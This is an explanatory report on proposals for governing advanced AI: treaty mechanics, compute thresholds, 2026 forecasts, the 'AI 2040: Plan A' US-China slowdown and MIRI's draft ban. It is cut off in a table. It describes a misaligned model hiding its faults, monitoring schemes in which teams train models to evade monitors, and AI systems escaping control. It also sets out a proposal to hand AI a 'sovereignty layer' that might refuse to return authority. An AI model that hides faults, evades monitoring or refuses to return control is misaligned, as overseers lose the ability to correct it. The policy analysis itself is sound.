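# Global Treaties, Constitutional Rights for AI Systems and Human Oversight: Proposals for Governing Advanced AI After 2040

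## What treaties, constitutional rights and human oversight mean, and why 2040

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most intellectual work, and some writers already count the strongest models of 2026. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Governing either one raises three questions. Which treaties have governments, lawyers and researchers proposed for advanced AI, and what would each oblige a state to do? Could AI systems warrant constitutional rights? And how can anyone enforce human oversight, the ability of people to understand, correct, stop or withdraw an AI system, when the developer, the chips and the users may be in three different countries?

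Decisions about treaties, constitutional rights and human oversight constrain one another. Suppose a treaty requires member states to shut down any AI system that escapes its developer's control, but the courts of one member state have given AI systems a constitutional right to continue existing. That state cannot honour both the treaty and the right, and a developer who dislikes the treaty has a reason to move there.

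### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once they have consented to it. Joint statements by heads of government and voluntary commitments by companies are not treaties.

A state normally consents to a treaty in two steps, by signing it and then ratifying it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets out the general rules, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's obligations until it ratifies. Domestic law determines who can ratify. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president can sign an AI treaty that the country never joins.

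Even then the treaty has no force until it meets its conditions for entry into force, usually a minimum number of ratifications. A strict condition can stall a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States, China and several others signed but have not ratified it, and the treaty has never entered into force. If an AI treaty requires American and Chinese ratification, either country can block it for everyone, but without that requirement it may enter into force only among states that train no leading models.

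States can also leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice when extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

A state that never joins a treaty has no obligations under it, and no world authority can make it join. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on any state, but each of its five permanent members holds a veto, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. Treaty parties therefore have to influence outsiders in other ways, such as offering benefits, withholding chips or trade, or applying their own law to foreign companies that sell in their markets (extraterritorial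 application). They also need ways to check that other parties are complying, known as verification, because a government that suspects a rival of secretly training a more powerful model has little reason to hold back its own companies.

### From legal person to constitutional right

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings are legal persons, and so is a shipping company once it is registered. The law must still specify which rights the company holds.

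Most of them are private-law rights, which apply against other persons. The company can own a ship, make a contract to carry grain, and sue a port that damages the hull. These rights don't help much against the government. For that the company would need a constitutional right, which protects it against the state and which an ordinary law cannot remove. Companies do have some constitutional rights (American courts protect their political speech, for instance), but they cannot vote. So an entity can have some of these rights without having them all, and letting an AI system own property would be a much smaller step than forbidding the state to delete it.

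Moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake, is a separate matter. A shipping company is a legal person although few people think it has moral status, and most legal systems class pigs as property although many people think pigs have it. A legislature could therefore make AI systems legal persons for commercial convenience without taking any view on whether they can suffer. A philosopher convinced that they can suffer would still have to argue that legal personality is the right remedy.

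Another use of the word "constitution" causes confusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote and published a document called Claude's constitution. It sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. No legislature adopted the document, and Anthropic can rewrite it. It gives Claude no rights that a court would enforce against a government or Anthropic.

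### Why treaty drafters count chips

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, one such chip would take more than 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 of them would take just under four months.

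That arithmetic is why drafters limit chips and FLOP instead of software. A trained model is a file, which anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost and send abroad in minutes. Ten thousand chips come from a handful of manufacturers and need a building with a heavy power supply, and inspectors can visit that building. Drafters could in principle regulate what a model can do, whatever its size, but that is difficult to determine. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

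A treaty with a fixed FLOP threshold would slowly stop covering the systems that worried its drafters, because better algorithms reduce the compute those systems need. Someone must therefore have the power to lower the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that compute in notable training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold each year. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years from now. Developers also improve models after the main training run, by giving them tools or better ways to choose among their own answers. Anthropic informally estimates that this adds a further threefold gain in efficiency each year (cited in MacAskill and Moorhouse,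 2025).

### When superintelligence may arrive

By late 2026, the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics and formidable at hacking, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

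AI was also speeding up its own development, which moved the forecasts. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on a composite of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the gain to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would therefore have done little about this acceleration unless it also covered the chips researchers use for experiments.

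Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Later that month, OpenAI published richer data on its own models and, as Mother Jones noted, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

Four sets of forecasts from 2026 can be compared with the 2040 date. The most recent and most alarming is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, published five days after the METR assessment. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives figures from Metaculus, a site that pools the predictions of hundreds of forecasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers.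 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Three of the four concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

| Source | Date | Milestone | Central estimate | Other estimates |
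|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | September 2026 | AGI | 2032 | 90% confidence by 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
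| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | |

Only the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the midpoint after 2040. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Multiplying that by the 25% for 2039 gives a roughly one-in-five chance of AGI before 2040, even on this panel's forecast.

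The panel's forecasts may be too slow. The panel answered before the METR assessment. It also expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

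The AI Futures Project's dates also deserve some caution, because they change a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the estimate for the full automation of coding back by three to five years. Eleven months later, the METR figures implied a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, which the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. All of the forecasters then put the "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than keep its best human researchers and have no AI. Their methods disagreed by more than a year. The main model, fitted to the METR estimate, gave February 2027, and an extrapolation of what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and worries that others are treating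 superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

All of the AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### What "after 2040" can mean

Without that condition, 2040 becomes a date that governments could choose. The AI Futures Project itself proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040, Axios' *First look* reported. On this reading, "after 2040" describes a world in which a deal has held for more than a decade. The rules on ratification and withdrawal then affect the date, because superintelligence could arrive much sooner if either government withdrew.

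After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in AI development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. Because the slowdown would be voluntary, it would not be binding under international law.

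The phrase can also mean a deadline for settling institutions and the legal status of AI systems, whether or not anyone slows the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fullest argument for settling them early. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI labour rivals human labour, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Courts and parliaments would not speed up to match. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

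MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all the hard questions to superintelligence, even if it shares human aims, because some problems will arrive before any such system does and some solutions are feasible only in advance. Their clearest example is an agreement to share power, which has to be made before anyone holds a decisive lead. They also want work to begin now on rules for the rights of digital beings, because early precedents may be difficult to reverse.

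If Lifland and colleagues are right and nobody slows AI development, lawmakers have a year or two to act. Planning for 2040 without an agreed delay means relying on the slowest of the 2026 forecasts, which come from groups that have so far tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress.

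## AI 2040: Plan A, a US-China deal to delay superintelligence

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its forecasts with *AI 2040*, an online plan for what governments should do about them. It presents the proposed US-China slowdown as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. They call their recommended course Plan A, and more than a dozen supplements cover topics such as how a state might hide chips.

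Plan A is a recommendation. Its authors don't expect governments to adopt it by default, but they do predict how the world would change if governments did. For example, the story's figure of only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37 is a forecast of life under the deal. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals fall apart once somebody tries to describe, in detail, a plausible world in which the proposal succeeds. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), revisions continued until at least 23 September, so figures from the July version may have changed.

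Kokotajlo described the alternatives to Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. An American president has to choose a plan in 2028 or 2029, after an election in which AI was the main issue. Under Plan D, the companies keep racing. Plan C adds safety rules, but only as many as the US can adopt without falling behind China, which means a delay of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects, and Plan S shuts development down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D. In all three, talks with China fail because Washington won't let Beijing verify American compliance.

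### From the 2029 deal to 2040

The two governments reach their deal in 2029, about a year before companies would have fully automated AI research. Training of new models stops for roughly six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Over the next year or two, the group grows into the Consortium, which includes most countries with large AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain.

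Each state in the Consortium regulates its own companies. Members can see one another's research, and a government that dislikes what it sees has to argue, bargain or threaten. Kokotajlo says the misreading of the plan that frustrates him most is that the Consortium is a world regulator. Smaller states have less say. Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario, but he gives only his own opinions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He describes the smaller states as near-powerless observers who accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

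Kokotajlo compares the deal to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs stayed in constant contact despite distrusting each other. He does not picture a grand signing, so Plan A might never become a treaty in the legal sense.

From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable a model may be, and they raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below it. By the mid-2030s, the best models match top human experts in nearly every profession, and the governments stop raising the ceiling.

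The number of AI systems keeps growing, though. Kokotajlo argues that an expert-level AI system is economically like a human worker, except that its population can double once or twice a year, as fast as factories make chips and robots. AI 2040 forecasts economic growth of about 85% in 2032–33. The governments in the scenario find this destabilising and use tradable permits for chips and robots to hold growth to about one doubling a year. The permit revenue funds a dividend to citizens, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation.

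Researchers use the later 2030s for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. At first they rely on containment, in which AI systems from several rival companies monitor each working model while other teams train models to evade the monitoring. Next they improve the training process until they have models that are honest in every situation anyone has managed to test. Then they use vast numbers of those models to develop alignment methods that would also work on AI smarter than people. If the models fail, the governments can extend the pause indefinitely. In the story, the models succeed, and development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

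### The four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible.

To buy time, the governments would ban the feedback loop in which AI systems design their successors faster than people can follow, but not all AI research. Kokotajlo thinks the few months that a company could spare in a race would not be enough, because a misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer needs to, and researchers might have to restart some training runs from scratch. Safe designs may also be less efficient. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written language, which people can read. He gives the hypothetical case of a model that reasons in unreadable internal numbers and is five times as efficient. Companies in a race would be under pressure to choose it.

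Research transparency depends on separating two kinds of data centre. Those that serve customers stay private, and engineers alter them so that they can't do large training runs. Those that train models publish real-time logs of their activity, including the training methods and the values that developers try to instil. Some of Kokotajlo's colleagues thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He objected that a company audited monthly could do dangerous work unseen between visits, and that a few officials can mistake dangerous work for harmless work. Rival companies reading the same logs have the skill to spot dangerous work and a motive to report it.

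The delay and transparency should spread AI more widely. If nobody can leap ahead through automated research, and everyone can read how the best models were made, companies in other countries will catch up. "AI 2040: Plan A" favors this spread because of the risk that one company or one president ends up commanding the world's only superhuman workforce.

The deal itself creates a danger, because the world keeps building chips throughout the slowdown. If the deal collapsed in 2035, companies could race with far more compute than they had in 2029. "AI 2040: Plan A" therefore calls for the buildup to be reversible, with each side able to destroy the other's new data centres.

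### Finding the chips

Each government first has to know where the other's chips are. Alexander describes a process in which the United States and China would take joint control of new supply, which is practical because there are so few chip makers. They would then look for existing chips, most of which are in large data centres, and use sales records from companies such as Nvidia to help trace the rest. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed sites where the other side's inspectors could check the monitoring devices.

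Chips could also help prove their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a message, the chip would sign a reply with a secret key, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. The weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the hardware would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He says a deal could start without the hardware if inspectors visited the data centres and confirmed by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. The owners would then lose the use of those chips while engineers spent six to eighteen months building the new system.

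Alexander says the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and cites the covert-project supplement for the method. Kokotajlo, citing the compute supplement, says about 99% of useful compute is in large data centres. If the missing 1.5% of chips all went to one secret project, there would still be about 66 monitored chips for every hidden one.

A single government would probably do worse than that. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson puts China's share of the world's compute before the deal at 8%. If China hid 1.5% of that, it would have about one in 800 of the world's chips in secret. The authors' worked example, a secret Chinese site under a hydroelectric power station, is larger, with the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips out of some 200 million worldwide, or one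 in 400.

*AI 2040: Plan A* calculates that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage. That figure can be roughly checked against another of its estimates, quoted by Davidson, that ten times the compute makes the final run to superintelligence about five times faster. By that rule, a project with one sixty-sixth of the compute would take about 19 times as long. If the monitored companies could make the run in a year, the hidden project would need about 19 years. If they could make it in three months, the hidden project would need less than five years, which would put the deal at risk well before 2040.

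Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could build superintelligence in two years must also think that today's companies could build it in months, and should be even more worried about having no deal. That is a good argument for making some deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would last another ten years.

The estimate is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* records that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". A reply in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that a secret project would struggle to stay undetected and to use the expert-level systems that the deal allows. It could still copy published ideas. To limit this, Plan A has the monitored companies advance mainly by adding chips, which a project with few chips can't copy.

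### Why the authors expect the deal to decay

Alexander draws his precedents from nuclear arms control. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, and its successor New START limited strategic weapons for most of three decades. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

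At least one of these cases is encouraging for Plan A, which has to last eleven years. The US Senate approved START, and the treaty ran its full fifteen-year term. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate, and his successor withdrew from it. An arrangement like the one Kokotajlo describes, with officials in daily contact and no ratified text, would be closer to the Iran deal and would have to survive the 2032 and 2036 presidential elections.

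Alexander gives other reasons not to prolong the delay. The hidden chips become more dangerous with time. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, university equipment may one day be enough, and no inspector could track that. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent. He concludes that the two governments should go as fast as they safely can and finish within a decade or two.

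### Mutually assured compute destruction

"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes two ways for each country to deprive the other of its new data centres if the deal breaks down. In the first, American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. In the second, American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, so that each country could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory, for example by firing missiles at northern Virginia. Kokotajlo would use both methods and is open to locations other than Mongolia and Canada. Mowshowitz calls the scheme a version of MAIM ("mutual assured AI malfunction"), an earlier proposal in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

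Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's rule, a run to superintelligence that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state that broke the deal could also use every published technique the Consortium had banned as too dangerous.

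At those speeds, detecting a violation days late could be fatal. A state planning to cheat could copy its models elsewhere and prepare troops to defend its data centres. The arrangement also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country could stop a European breakout alone.

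Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threatened punishment for cheating. Fear of retaliation prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the punishment. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

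China would have another reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. Each country keeps its pre-deal chips in "cold storage", which the other side can't touch. By Davidson's figures, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but China has 8% of the compute in cold storage and the United States has 80%. If China punished a violation, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

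Kokotajlo says the drawback is deliberate, because he doesn't want governments destroying data centres over a tariff. He accepts that a future president with a plausible safety case might press ahead, and that other states might let it happen because they think things would probably turn out fine. Even then, he argues, the world would be better off than with no deal, because it would have had years of slower progress and open research. This is convincing if the other states have judged the risk correctly, but much less so if they are just slow to decide, because by Davidson's calculation the race could be over in days.

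Davidson suggests that governments first ban new AI chips and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. They could switch to adding chips later, whereas a world that had already built the data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo would be "very happy" with such a variant. He prefers adding chips because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, because new designs are more likely than larger models to break existing safety methods, and because spare compute makes it easier to use safe designs that are less efficient. These are reasons to add chips eventually, but they don't rebut Davidson's argument for adding them later.

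### Progress that needs few chips

Monitoring data centres does little to control an AI algorithm that needs only modest hardware. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that researchers will probably discover and publish such an algorithm if they remain free to share ideas. The commenter wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's transparency.

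A member of the team replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge safety claims, but might be worth considering if there were the political will for them. Another reply said the secrecy proposal was flawed because, if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient algorithm and each could run it without the other knowing.

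How serious the problem is depends on how much algorithmic progress requires large amounts of compute. One commenter in the thread estimated that about 90% does, without giving a source. Even if that is right, transparency carries a risk. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, pointed out that newly published techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. No government can recall those models, because developers have already released them for anyone to download.

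In the launch thread, another participant proposed "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance slowly. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave much less hardware that could fuel a rapid AI advance than Plan A would, but hidden chips would matter more. Under Plan A, the monitored stock grows about 100-fold by 2033, so a 66 to 1 ratio of monitored to hidden chips becomes several thousand to 1 if the hidden stock stays the same size. If the supply were frozen, the ratio would stay near 66 to 1 while the software on both sides improved.

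### Officials, politics and timing

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the early years of the deal, before officials have gained experience. In *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, John Jerome argues that the people in charge can explain away evidence of danger, and he suggests a standard of conduct for them. Kokotajlo relies on published logs, a slower pace and rival companies that will argue the other side, and says he can't see a better way to build superintelligence. He says anyone who finds that too risky should support a full shutdown.

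The plan also assumes a lot about American politics. Alexander acknowledges that in the scenario the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who once worked at OpenAI, argues in his critique *Selective optimism* that domestic concerns might drive AI policy in the United States and China more than their rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely accepts this and now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to do the same.

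He tentatively suggests a rule that would make leading companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

China's leaders might still refuse. Kokotajlo thinks they probably believe time is on their side, and would want a deal only if they feared losing control of AI or accepted that they couldn't catch up. Smuggling could spoil a deal that both sides wanted, because Beijing can't account for chips it can't find.

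The deal's date is the more pressing problem. In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the 2029 deal in the story. If the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, the deal would come about two years too late to prevent automated research. That strengthens the case for starting with domestic rules.

### Who has the final say after 2040

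Alexander describes the end of the plan more fully than Kokotajlo does. Once researchers are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give them what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, while humans keep the policy layer. The American president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear weapons, the AI system controlling the missiles would refuse. Alexander reasons that the remaining dangers, such as war and a collapse of the deal, come from people.

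This handover comes before superintelligence. In the story, the AI systems start advancing rapidly towards superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says that this is only for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it. The pace after 2040 therefore depends largely on the judgement of AI systems.

The handover would end ordinary human oversight of these functions. An AI system that can overrule a president during a coup may also be able to refuse to return authority to a legitimate government. Alexander hopes for systems that researchers can prove to be aligned, or at least "corrigible", meaning they accept correction. But a system that accepts correction from whoever is in office can't protect the missiles from that person, so someone would have to decide in advance whose corrections count. In replies to critics, the team conceded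 that making AI systems philosophically competent enough for such a role may be very difficult, and that it should have thought about this more carefully.

*AI 2040: Plan A* covers the longer future in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that in both, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Some people buy up others' galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. For enforcement, the supplement suggests a requirement on every probe sent to colonise space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops this idea into a proposal for superintelligent surveillance. These global agreements would be much harder to reverse than the US-China deal.

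The supplement also touches indirectly on the standing of AI systems. According to the supplement, defining the precise limits of torture and slavery may take reflection by a superintelligence, and a side note raises the question of what a negatively-valenced experience, one that feels bad, really is. An AI system's moral status could depend on the answer, so the supplement in effect postpones that question until superintelligence exists. The handover needn't change AI systems' legal standing, since a state could let an AI system control its missiles without giving it any rights. Alexander comes closer to treating AI systems as parties in their own right when he proposes that people prepare to trade with any that escape, instead of treating them purely as enemies.

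### The authors' odds

"AI 2040: Plan A" gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, the two estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. These numbers are judgements, and Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it with Lawfare.

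The group has also tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. Roughly ten began with the United States and China interested in a Plan A deal. Those went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two games, the players limited compute without making research transparent, safety research made little progress, and a new administration removed the limits and raced to superintelligence. In another, the AI systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

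Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. He would lean towards a full shutdown if he became convinced that states could keep such agreements stable for decades.

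## The draft agreement to ban superintelligence

Plan A would let companies keep improving their models up to a limit that rises over time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead want to stop almost all progress in general-purpose AI, and they have drafted a legal text to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026.

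Scher and colleagues start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. It argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues think governments should act even if they doubt this, because no other field would tolerate a 10% chance of extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can outperform people at every task.

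The agreement has no end date, and the halt could last decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and there is a single monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. The authors describe their numbers as best guesses and expect governments to split the contents among several agreements.

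### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council acts by consensus, so each has a veto. It appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which keeps the registers, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the rules. In an emergency the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

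Other states can join, and the Council can add members. Until it does, a country such as India or France would have to accept amendments it could not vote on. The authors reason that the agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to consent to a change.

The book's website has a more conventional version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency whose member states each have one vote at an annual conference. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an agency council with fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, that decides most questions by majority.

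The difference matters most for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A majority of the fifteen could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site, whereas under MIRI's consensus rule either government could block an inspection on its own territory. If that happened, Scher and colleagues would rely on each side's satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. Each side would also learn something from the other's veto.

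### The ban and its thresholds

Article I commits each state not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that, the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

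The limits depend on the FLOP used in training. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission. From 10²² to 10²⁴, they must submit their code, give officials supervised access to their data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless the Technical Body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

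A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. The limit is meant only to prevent major improvements to these models, which people are expected to go on using.

The drafters set the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which was already below what leading models used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The drafters wanted a margin for better algorithms, and they point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits that forced navies to scrap existing ships. But the margin was small. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with DeepSeek-V3's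 compute a year earlier. To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to start at about 3 × 10²³.

### How long a permitted cluster would take

Anyone could own up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that became a standard unit of AI computing power, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The book's website notes that 16 is twice the number the book gives as clearly safe.

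Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly such a cluster could reach the lower threshold. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed compared with 16-bit numbers, and achieve half their maximum output.

- One H100 performs 990 × 10¹² operations a second in the 16-bit format. Doubling that gives 1.98 × 10¹⁵.
- At half the maximum output, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 9.9 × 10¹⁴ a second.
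- For 16 chips, 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 16 = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ a second.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1.584 × 10¹⁶ × 86,400 = 1.37 × 10²¹ a day.
- Reaching 10²² therefore takes 10²² ÷ (1.37 × 10²¹) = 7.3 days.

The same cluster would need 73 days to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could cross the monitored threshold in a week without anyone noticing. The draft leaves this gap because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Two years is a long time to run an illegal project, but this protection weakens as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the cluster could match today's 10²⁴ run in 81 days.

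Larger clusters are much faster. The authors give these figures, with the date by which they expect states to have registered clusters of each size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
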